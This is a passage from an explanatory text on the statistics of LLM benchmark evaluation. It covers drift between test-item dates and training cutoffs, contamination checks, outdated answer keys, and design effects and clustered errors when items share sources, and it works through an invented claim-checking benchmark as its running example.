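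The dates of test documents and the training cutoffs of models are both less definite than they sound. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) scored models by year on papers from the preprint server arXiv. It dated each paper by the latest update to its record, so a 2009 paper updated in 2015 counts as a 2015 paper. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated training cutoffs by finding dates where a model's results change abruptly, and compared its estimates with the developers' published dates and the models' own answers. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025, the model's answer was April 2024, and the measurements showed breaks in February 2023 and December 2024.

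### Four causes of a trend

A score can change with the date of the items for at least four reasons:

1. The training data contain some of the items or their answers (contamination), and older items have had more time to spread.
2. The language and subject matter of the cases change, so later ones are harder, easier or less familiar.
3. Some reference answers were right when the compilers wrote them and have since become false.
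4. The compilers, or the archive they used, collected different things in different years.

These causes have different consequences for 2026. If older claims were contaminated, even 77% is too high an estimate, because claims about new papers can't be in the training data. If subject matter is drifting away from what Model A learned, the decline may continue. If the compilers collected different kinds of claim each year, Model A may be as accurate as before.

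### Drift in language and subject matter

In 2021 Lazaridou and colleagues showed that language models do worse on text from after their training period and that making the models larger does not fix this, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918. In 2022 Luu and colleagues measured the effect on eight tasks and found that further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss. The same year Yao and colleagues released Wild-Time, a benchmark of shifts over time in many domains and the source of the arXiv data mentioned above.

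Thomas and colleagues have since tracked the drift year by year in three large collections of web text that developers use for training. All three begin in 2013, and they end in 2022, 2024 and 2025. In each, documents grew longer and more compressible, and the mix of topics and grammatical forms grew steadily less like that of 2013. By one measure of meaning, the change within a single collection over time was about as large as the difference between two of the collections in 2013. Text that looks AI-generated became much more common after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the other trends began well before then.

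They then trained a small model (411 million parameters) from scratch on the text of each single year, and tested every model on every year. The measure was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. Some years' text is harder to predict than others', so they subtracted the loss of the model that had learned from the test year itself. With $L(s,t)$ for the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, the excess loss is

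$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

Excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between them. It grew faster when a model from the earlier year was tested on the later year's text than when the later model was tested on the earlier year's. Part of the reason may be that a 2020 web crawl still contains pages from 2014, whereas a 2014 crawl contains nothing from 2020.

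A deployed model is always trained on earlier data and used on later data, which is the harder direction. A random split of dated items into training and test sets hides this difficulty, because items of the same age end up in both. A split by date matches real use by putting everything up to a chosen day in the training set and everything later in the test set. The experiment doesn't show how many points a benchmark score would lose, because its models were small and predicting text is not the same as getting a task right. Each model was also trained on one year's text, whereas a commercial model is trained on many years at once.

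### When the collection changes

The sharpest yearly change in all three web collections came in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. All three consist of web pages copied by the organisation Common Crawl, which announced at the time that it had added pages within two "hops" of the million most popular domains on a list by the company Alexa. Much of the abrupt jump in the text's properties that year comes from a change in which pages the crawler visited, rather than in how people write.

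The same thing could explain Model A's scores. Suppose its accuracy stayed at 90% for biomedicine, 80% for physics and 50% for social science, as in the earlier weighted-average calculation. Suppose also that the compilers had access to the social-science journal only from 2018 and found fewer biomedical claims each year.

| Year | Biomedicine | Physics | Social science | Correct answers | Score |
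| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 180 | 20 | 0 | 162 + 16 + 0 = 178 | 89% |
| 2018 | 150 | 40 | 10 | 135 + 32 + 5 = 172 | 86% |
| 2019 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 108 + 48 + 10 = 166 | 83% |
| 2020 | 90 | 80 | 30 | 81 + 64 + 15 = 160 | 80% |
| 2021 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 54 + 80 + 20 = 154 | 77% |

The columns add up to the benchmark's 600, 300 and 100 claims, and the yearly scores match the first table, even though the model's accuracy on each topic is the same every year. In that case, the model would score 83% in a 2026 deployment with the benchmark's overall mix, and 64% for the publisher with 60% social science, as the reweighting gave. If the changing topic mix explains the decline, extending the straight line to 2026 makes no sense. Biomedicine's share falls by 15 percentage points a year and would reach zero in 2023, so the decline could not continue in the same way until 2026.

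The compilers can distinguish the two explanations by reporting accuracy for each topic within each year. If Model A gets 90% of biomedical claims right in both 2017 and 2021, the topic mix is responsible. The check is weakest for social science, where the trend matters most to the publisher, because there are no social-science claims from 2017 and only ten from 2018. It would also miss a change within a topic, such as a growing share of interview studies in social science.

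### Search engines tested month by month

LongEval, an annual evaluation campaign for search systems, repeats the same test on collections from successive dates. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition in which teams developed systems on data from the French search engine Qwant, covering June 2022 to February 2023. The organisers then tested those systems on later months, without retraining. They scored each system from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing relevant documents nearer the top of its first ten results.

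The best system in March 2023 scored 0.546 that month and 0.368 in August, a drop of about a third. BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, fell only 10%, from 0.282 to 0.254. BM25 is a useful control because it has no training cutoff and isn't trained on past searches, so its decline must come from changes in the queries, the documents or the relevance judgments. The best system in March used relevance information from earlier months, which probably became less useful as the queries and documents changed. Some of the organisers' measures compare every system with BM25, which removes part of the change that affects all systems alike.

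The order of the systems changed much less than their scores. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair, was 0.893 between March and August, so about 95% of pairs kept their order. The campaign's plan, also called *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), reports that in the 2024 edition, rankings by score at two dates agreed closely, but rankings by the size of the drop did not.

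For scientific search, the 2025 results showed the opposite trend. Most systems scored higher in January 2025 than in late 2024, one of them rising from 0.102 to 0.292, and tau was only 0.5, so roughly a quarter of pairs changed places. Two months is a short time for science to change, and the earlier test had only 99 queries while the later one had 492 different ones, so the difference may be due more to the queries than to the date. A year later the trend reversed. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (Wu and Yang, 2026) reports official BM25 scores of 0.270 in the spring of 2025, 0.236 in the summer and 0.140 in the autumn. Its best system, which searches the full text of papers and takes account of publication dates, fell less steeply, from 0.285 to 0.180. BM25 is a formula that cannot go out of date, yet it lost almost half its score in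 six months, so a fall in a model's score over the same period would be poor evidence that the model had aged.

### Answers that expire

The correct answer to a question can change over time, which is a form of concept shift. Law provides clear examples because amendments take effect on a known date. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a language model to help write 312 questions about German statutes that have changed, and experts checked the questions. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to a landlord's notice. The objection is valid because the law has required only text form since January 2025. Before that, it required a signed letter, so an objection by email would have been invalid.

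The test covered five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, though not all of them answered every type of question. Models did much worse when the law had changed after their cutoff and they had no way to look it up. Web search helped unreliably and introduced the opposite error, since models then tended to use the newest version of the law even for old cases. In one such case, a police officer ordered a blood test in March 2017 without a judge's approval, although a judge was available. The order was unlawful then but would be lawful today, because the law changed that August. Supplying only the statutes in force on the date of the facts substantially improved results on all types of question.

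*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) shows that recent training data don't ensure that a model applies the right version of a rule. Its 3,050 questions cover 644 official Bangladeshi customs documents from 1969 to 2025, in which each version of a rule is correct for its own period. The study tested nine models whose training cutoffs were later than the newest document, and the best average accuracy was 68.5%. When a prompt included a version that did not govern the date in question, the best model detected this in only 26.7% of cases.

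Vladika and colleagues, as summarised by Prior and colleagues, tested eight models on medical questions whose verdicts had changed with new evidence. The models often gave the outdated verdict, apparently because older literature dominates their training data.

The answer key can also be out of date. A test from 2024 would mark the tenant's email as invalid, and a model that had learned the new rule would lose a point for being right. Older items are more likely to have outdated answers, which would tend to lower scores on the oldest claims. Model A does best on those claims, so outdated answers are unlikely to explain its trend. Its task also avoids some of the problem. A later trial can change whether a claim is true, but it doesn't change whether a 2018 paper supports the claim, unless the journal corrects the paper. A publisher that uses the verdicts to decide what is true in 2026 is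 therefore using them for something the benchmark doesn't measure. One remedy is to put the date in the question. StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles, begins each item with the date on which it is supposed to be asked.

### Contamination as a rival explanation

Evaluators usually check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. If it does better on the earlier ones, they suspect that it has seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can wrongly flag a model that has not seen them. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have read the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. They attribute this to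 models having more and fresher information about the time close to their cutoffs, which makes near-term questions easier without any leak.

They also proved that scores alone can't settle the matter. Let $m$ be the observed error on items from before the cutoff, $m_0$ the error the model would have had without leaked answers, and $L$ the reduction that leakage brings. Then

$$m = m_0 - L,$$

and the test reveals only $m$. Model A's error is 0.17, so $m_0$ could be anything from 0.17, if nothing leaked, to 1, if every correct answer came from memory. Its honest accuracy on these claims could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 83%. Nobody would believe the lower end, but the reason for disbelief comes from outside the scores, and more claims of the same kind would not narrow the range.

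Even partial memory of an outcome has a large effect on the score. Forecasts in this study are scored by squared error, so moving a forecast halfway towards a remembered outcome cuts its error to a quarter, which is three quarters of the benefit of full memorisation. To measure this directly, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. That copy had an advantage even with one document per question, and the advantage grew steadily with more. They also re-analysed an experiment in which other researchers had planted benchmark items in training data. Sixteen copies of an item raised accuracy by about 21 points.

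One way to detect memorised answers is to look for a jump in a model's scores at its training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, but memorised answers stop at a particular date. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with known release dates, GPT-4o's success rate jumped by 9 points at its October 2023 cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other models' cutoffs or at dates with no cutoff. Results for newer models are less clear. Zhang and Stadie found a jump at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff when they compared the model with archived forecasts of related models, but not in a less sensitive comparison with models from other companies. Three other leading models also showed no significant jump in the second comparison, though it could have missed moderate leaks.

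Another method is to compare the model with a control whose training data can't contain the answers but whose legitimate knowledge fades in the same way. Neither method currently works for Model A. All the claims in the test predate the model's cutoff, so there is no jump to look for, and a clean control would need a cutoff before 2017, when language models were far too weak to use for comparison. The compilers would have to add claims from shortly before and after June 2025.

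The lack of a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff does not show that a test is sound. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers dated May 2023 to June 2025, then tested eight models with cutoffs inside that period. Across the two subjects, the models scored on average 2.19 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats sixteen results as independent although all the models faced the same pool of questions. Still, all eight models scored higher on the physics questions from after their cutoffs.

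When Zhang and colleagues turned abstracts of the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, scores again fell after the models' training cutoffs. The three models they tested lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points, as graded by an AI judge, and three older models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 on a similar set. A further experiment suggests this is because models are more likely to recall the source paper when given fill-in-the-blank questions than when given rewritten ones. For 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, they estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones.

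This explains the missing drop but not the rise. Zhang and colleagues call the rise an open question and suggest that the growing number of arXiv papers may include more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. If so, the change in available papers moved scores in the opposite direction from contamination and could hide it. Model A's decline might likewise combine several effects, some of which raised its scores.

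### How well old scores predict new ones

A user can also set the causes aside and ask how well past scores have predicted later ones. Thomas and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets with dated items. Six use scientific papers, for tasks such as assigning a paper to an arXiv category, matching citations to papers or labelling the parts of an abstract. The other six cover patents, court decisions, financial reports, news and software vulnerabilities. The study tested 13 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. It ran the six Qwen3 models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and counted each version separately, for a total of 19.

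They also ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on two of the datasets. Both versions scored lower on later papers in citation matching, which covers 2012 to 2025, but higher on later articles in StreamingQA, which covers news from 2007 to 2020. The decline may come partly from longer reference lists, because the models choose among the papers that the source cites and a longer list contains more wrong options. The rise may reflect how much more the web contains about recent events. On both datasets, neither version's pooled score matched its accuracy in the latest years.

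To measure how quickly scores become outdated, Thomas and colleagues used a model's score from one year to predict its score in a later year. The average error grew with each additional year between the two, both for GPT-5.6 and for the 19 open models, and the largest errors grew most. At monthly intervals, the 90th-percentile error rose by 2.5 percentage points as the evaluations aged from one month to 48.

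They then compared ways of predicting the next period's score from all earlier ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of these methods. The first two result columns cover the main datasets, and the last covers 28 models on LiveCodeBench.

| Method | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
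| Straight line | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Average that favours recent scores | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Predicting the next year's score from the latest year instead of the average of past years removes about a third of the error. On the main datasets the gain is about one point, so for many of these tasks a score pooled over many years still predicted the next year fairly well. On the programming problems the gain is seven points. Contamination could have exaggerated that gain by inflating scores on older problems, but when Thomas and colleagues used only problems from after each model's cutoff, the latest month still had 39% less error than the average.

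Better forecasts also led to better choices between models. For each group of candidates, Thomas and colleagues picked the model with the highest predicted score and checked how it did in the next period. With yearly data, the methods that used dates were about half as likely as the plain average to pick a model more than two points worse than the best. The most extreme case was the arXiv classification task. Selecting by the plain average meant choosing Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years tested, because it had led in the early years, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of them.

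Recency did not always help. With monthly data, picking the model with the best latest score led to worse choices than picking the one with the best average, even though the latest score was the more accurate forecast. Thomas and colleagues explain this by splitting the forecast error $e_{m,t}$ for model $m$ in period $t$ into two parts:

$$e_{m,t} = \bar{e}_t + \tilde{e}_{m,t}.$$

$\bar{e}_t$ is the average error of all the models in that period, and $\tilde{e}_{m,t}$ is the rest of an individual model's error. As with the gap between Models A and B, an error that all the models share doesn't affect their order. In the monthly data, using the latest score reduced the total error by 19.8% compared with using the average, but it reduced the part that can change a ranking by only 3.3%. Chronos-2 reduced that part by 23.3%, and its choices did improve.

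In a separate experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained models either on all web text up to a given year or on only the last five years of it. Training on recent text usually gave better results on the next year's web pages and biomedical abstracts, but made no clear difference on arXiv papers. Evaluating on text from the latest year identified the better of the two models 97% of the time across the three kinds of text. With evaluation text five years old, the success rate fell to 51% on web text, no better than chance, but barely changed on biomedical abstracts and arXiv papers. Old scientific text was therefore still useful for choosing between these two ways of training, although old arXiv papers were a poor guide to which of the 19 models would classify new ones best.

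A publisher can run the same kind of check on Model A by hiding the 2021 claims and predicting their score from the earlier years. The average of 2017 to 2020 is 84.5%, which misses the actual 77% by 7.5 points. The 2020 score of 80% misses by 3 points, and the straight line predicts the 2021 score exactly. This supports the 62% forecast for 2026, but less strongly than the exact match suggests. The invented scores fall in a perfect line, which real scores seldom do, and in the yearly data from Thomas and colleagues the straight line was the least accurate of the methods that used dates. Their forecasts also looked only one period ahead, whereas 2026 is five years after the last claims in the test. The benchmark's years are at most four years apart, so it can't be used to test any method that far ahead. Even if the decline continues at the same rate, sampling error alone gives the line's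 forecast a margin of about 12 points, so Model A's accuracy in 2026 could be anywhere from 50% to 74%.

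## How few sources widen the uncertainty of a score

Most of the margins of error given so far treat the 1,000 claims as independent. So does the usual interval around Model A's score. With $N$ independent items, the standard error of a score $\hat{a}$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{1000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 83% plus or minus 2.3 points.

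The compilers, however, took a hundred claims from each of ten journals. Claims from the same journal share editors, a house style and often a circle of authors, so they tend to be about equally hard to check. If Model A fails on half of the first twenty claims from the social-science journal, it will probably fail on about half of the next eighty. We therefore learn less about how well it handles social science from those eighty claims than we would from eighty taken from different journals.

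### Clark's argument about words

Herbert Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) criticized the statistics used in psychology experiments on language, which had this same problem. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell its central thought experiment, which Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results would hold up with new participants tested on the same words, because the favored words on each list really are easier. Neither result is evidence of a difference between nouns and verbs in general.

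Both experimenters treated their words as a fixed effect, as if the words they tested were the whole language. They should have treated the words as a random effect, because sampling words adds chance variation just as sampling participants does. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases false positives came at least ten times as often as intended. Brain-imaging researchers have made the same mistake with pictures and sounds. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, most of them would question a study that compared five people with five others, yet many routinely compare sets of stimuli that are just as small.

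In the invented benchmark, journals play the part of Clark's words. With ten other journals, Model A's score might settle somewhere other than 83%.

Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in random 20-item lists of mangoes and peaches, and it was right on 48.2% of 500 lists. When they replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it was right on 29.6%. The usual margin of error for 500 lists is about 4 points, but it covers only other random lists of the same two words. If other choices, such as which words to use, also affect the score, the usual margin is only a lower bound on the real one.

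### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which Leslie Kish set out in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. It depends on the within-source correlation $\rho$, the share of the total variance in marks that lies between sources. The sources don't differ if $\rho$ is 0, and every item from a source gets the same mark if it is 1.

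The formula follows from adding up covariances. Each item has variance $\sigma^2$, and with $m$ items per source it also has $m-1$ companions, with each of which it shares a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the score is therefore

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Big[N\sigma^2 + N(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracketed term on the right is the design effect. Dividing $N$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score.

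Suppose Model A's accuracy in each journal equals its accuracy on the journal's topic: 90% in the six biomedical journals, 80% in the three physics journals and 50% in the social-science journal. The variance of these ten figures around 83% is 0.0141, and the variance of a single mark is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411, so $\rho$ is about 0.10. Because each claim shares its journal with 99 others, even this small $\rho$ gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.10 = 10.9 and an effective sample size of about 92.

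Here is what the compilers would get from other ways of collecting claims if $\rho$ stayed at 0.10.

| Evaluation set | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 claims from 10 journals | 10.9 | 92 |
| 10,000 claims from 10 journals | 100.9 | 99 |
| 1,000 claims from 100 journals | 1.9 | 526 |
| 200 claims from 100 journals | 1.1 | 182 |

With $J$ equally represented journals, the effective sample size cannot exceed $J/\rho$, which is 100 here. Collecting ten times as many claims from the same journals would therefore barely increase it. Collecting only a fifth of the current number, but from a hundred journals, would roughly double it.

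The number of journals can itself mislead if one of them dominates. A simple measure of concentration is one over the sum of the squared shares,

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2},$$

where $s_j$ is the share of items from source $j$. Ten equal shares give 10. If one journal supplied 550 of the claims and the other nine supplied 50 each, the measure would be 3.1, although the benchmark would still cover ten journals. For unequal sources, $N/J_{\text{eff}}$ takes the place of $m$ in the design effect, which would rise to about 33 and leave an effective sample of 30. Kish's approximation, which uses the average number of items per source, would still give 10.9, so it is safe only when sources contribute similar numbers. A reader can work out $J_{\text{eff}}$ from a benchmark's composition alone, without any model's results, but it doesn't show how much the sources differ in difficulty.

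### An interval with the journal as the unit

To account for variation between journals, one can treat the benchmark as ten measurements, one per journal. The ten accuracies have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, and dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 4.0 points. Ten journals leave only nine degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96. The interval is therefore 83% plus or minus 9 points, or 74% to 92%.

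This calculation treats the ten journals as random draws from a large population of journals, so the mix of fields would also vary between draws. It weights every journal equally and works best when accuracies spread evenly around their average. The social-science journal accounts for 77% of the squared deviations in Model A's accuracies, so with ten journals the 9 points are a rough figure.

A user may have a narrower claim in mind. Write $T$ for the number of journals the claim covers, $\sigma_b$ for the standard deviation of true accuracy between journals (about 12 points for Model A) and $\sigma_w$ for the standard deviation of marks within a journal (about 36 points). Then the variance of the score is

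$$\left(1-\frac{J}{T}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}.$$

If the conclusion concerns only the ten journals in the benchmark, $T$ equals $J$ and the first term disappears. The margin is then 2.2 points, slightly narrower than the usual 2.3, because the number of claims from each journal no longer varies. If the conclusion concerns twenty journals, of which the compilers drew ten, the margin is about 6.6 points, and it reaches 9 only when the population of journals is large.

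The 9-point margin is also too wide if the mix of fields is fixed. Most of the spread between journals comes from the difference between biomedicine and social science, which adds no uncertainty for a user who knows that 60% of the claims will always be biomedical. Only differences between journals in the same field then count. The invented accuracies don't differ within biomedicine or physics, though real ones would. Social science has a single journal, so the benchmark contains no evidence about how much such journals differ. If their accuracies typically vary by 10 points, the margin would rise only to about 3 points at the benchmark's 10% share of social science. For the publisher with 60% social science, the margin around the reweighted 64% would grow from 6 points to 13.

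*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) confirms that a good fit of the design-effect formula doesn't establish which interval is right. Qiu grouped MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, then built small tests from 12 combinations at a time. The correlation was 0.40, and the usual 95% intervals contained the score on the whole pool only 58% of the time. Widening them by the square root of the design effect raised this to 95%. But the groups mattered only because their mix changed from test to test. When every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the uncorrected intervals contained the target 99% of the time.

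### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST's report AI 800-3 (February 2026) makes the same distinction for questions, separating benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions as well as variation in the model's answers. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

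Keller and colleagues compared ways to compute confidence intervals for 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). The common method, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Their alternative, a generalized linear mixed model, is a regression that gives each question its own difficulty and treats those difficulties as random. It produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires extra assumptions about the data.

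Fitting a mixed-effects model also shows where the uncertainty comes from. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Their results varied more from question to question on the table task but were more consistent on each question. Asking the same table questions again would therefore add less precision than writing new ones.

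A and B show the same pattern with journals in place of questions. If we treat the claims as independent and the two models' marks as unrelated, A leads by 3.5 points, plus or minus 3.4, which just excludes a tie. But A leads by 10 points in six journals, ties in three and trails by 25 in one. Treating each journal as a single observation leaves the average lead at 3.5 points but widens the margin of error to 7.9, so the ten journals can't show which model would do better across journals in general.

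### Clustered standard errors and mixed models in practice

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors, a tool from the social sciences, to language-model benchmarks. They don't require anyone to estimate $\rho$ first. If $s_{i,c}$ is the mark on item $i$ from source $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the overall score, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE_{\text{usual}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s}).$$

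The triple sum in the formula for the clustered standard error runs over all pairs of items from the same source. It grows when items from one source tend to be right or wrong together and is near zero when they are unrelated. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

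The formula understates the error when there are few sources. For Model A it gives a standard error of 3.8 points and a margin of 7.4, while the calculation that allows for nine degrees of freedom gives a margin of 9. Qiu measured the size of this effect on GSM-Symbolic, whose problems are variants of school mathematics templates. Qiu drew 1,000 tests of each kind, with 100 problems per test, and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained a small open model's score on the whole pool.

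| Make-up of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Usual interval contains the target | Interval from resampling whole templates contains it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

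The usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, while the actual spread more than tripled. Resampling whole templates, an approach similar to Miller's formula, helped a great deal, but coverage was still too low with ten templates because ten are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu's remedy is to estimate $\rho$ on other data. With an estimate from 15 other questions, the interval for ten templates reached 93% coverage. Coverage was only 76% on a more lenient measure, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

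About three quarters of the variance on GSM-Symbolic lay between templates, so doubling the variants of each template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. This share differs a good deal across benchmarks. On SWE-bench, typically about 3% of the variance lay between the 12 code repositories that supply its programming tasks. Qiu also found that one model's correlation does not reliably predict another's.

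Even a tiny correlation between questions from the same source matters when each source supplies many questions. MMLU-Pro averages 859 questions in each of its 14 subjects. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of neighbouring models near the top of its ranking. The median within-subject correlation of the gap between the two models was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair the design effect was 31.5, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects. These figures matter much more for claims about subjects outside the 14 than for claims about the 14 themselves.

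Clustered questions can also make a leaderboard's top model look more clearly ahead than the evidence supports. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules. They put the effective sample size at about 130, little more than one question per rule, which implies a within-rule correlation of about 0.9. When they computed intervals for the ratings by resampling questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had what they call a "clean lead" over GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tests that treated each rule as the unit couldn't separate the three models.

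Evaluators who compare many models at once can use a mixed model. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes each mark as

$$s = \mu + \alpha_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{source}} + \delta_{\text{item}} + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is the model's own advantage, $u$ and $\delta$ are random effects for the source and the item, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining noise. The model reproduces Miller's results for two models under certain assumptions, chiefly that items within a source are all equally correlated. Mandujano Reyes tried it on six small open models and 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, with subjects as the sources. Before any correction for making 15 comparisons, 5 pairs of models differed significantly, and after it 3 did. The mixed model confirmed 2 of those and narrowly missed the other.

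The equation is less suitable for comparing A and B. The source term $u$ is the same for every model, so it cancels out of the difference between two models' marks. It captures journals that are hard for every model, but not journals that are hard only for A, and these are why A's lead is so uncertain. Capturing them requires a further term for each combination of model and source. *DEPART* (2026), a study of 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, includes such terms for combinations of model and language.

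*evalci* (2026), a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons, makes these methods easier to apply. It was written because most evaluations still lack error bars. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers report the within-source correlation as well as the number of clusters. A reader can calculate a design effect from these two figures and the number of items.

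### If nobody drew the sources at random

One can object that none of these intervals is justified, because the compilers did not draw journals at random. They probably chose journals that were open access, well known or easy to process. Statistical inference measures the risk of an unlucky random draw, and that risk does not exist when nothing was drawn at random. Koplenig (2019) illustrates the risk with flowers picked at random in a rainforest.

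The 9-point interval isn't guaranteed to cover the truth 95% of the time, as the objection says. Qiu's coverage figures don't provide that guarantee, because they come from templates that a computer drew at random from a known pool. But the usual 2.3-point interval has the same weakness, because it requires claims that are drawn at random and independent of one another. Miller describes the population behind such intervals as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Anyone who accepts the objection in full should drop both intervals and report only that Model A judged 830 of these 1,000 claims correctly.

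*How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) criticised how psychology researchers had applied Clark's remedy. As Schuurman (2011) summarises the argument, experimenters often match their words carefully instead of drawing them at random, and matching removes much of the bias that worried Clark. Benchmarks do something similar when they give every model the same items. This cancels difficulty that all models share, but it doesn't remove the variation in A's lead from one journal to another.

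Even without a random draw, the spread between sources shows how far the score could move if these ten journals were replaced by others that differ from one another as much. An evaluator can also recompute the score with each journal left out in turn, which requires no assumptions about sampling. Model A scores 86.7% without the social-science journal and between 82.2% and 83.3% when any other single journal is left out, so the social-science journal has an unusually large influence on the result.

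Neither method detects a bias that all ten journals share. If the compilers preferred journals with clear abstracts, and Model A does better on clear abstracts, its score is too high in all ten, so the spread between them doesn't reveal the bias. The compilers could avoid this by listing the journals they want the benchmark to represent and drawing from the list at random. If they drew 100 journals and took ten claims from each, the margin for the 1,000 claims would be about 3.2 points, assuming the same correlation as before.

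## Journals, sites and repositories: when a score depends on where the items came from

Benchmark compilers usually take items from the journals, websites or code repositories that are easiest to get, although drawing sources at random from a list would guard against a lopsided choice. A lopsided choice can raise or lower a score, and adding more items from the same sources doesn't correct it. The score may shift because a model recognises where an item came from and answers on that basis, because a source selects or formats its documents in a way that makes them easier or harder than most, or because people label items from different sources by different rules. When one source supplies all the items on a topic, nobody can separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the source.

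### Recognising the source instead of reading the item

Suppose another claim-checking test has a hundred claims from each of ten journals. In five of the journals the papers support 90% of the claims, and in the other five only 10%. A model that answers "supported" for every claim from the first five journals and "unsupported" for every claim from the rest, without using the claims' content, gets 90% right, which beats Model A's 83%. On an eleventh journal, where the papers support half the claims, it gets 50%.

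The accuracy that a model can reach from the source alone is

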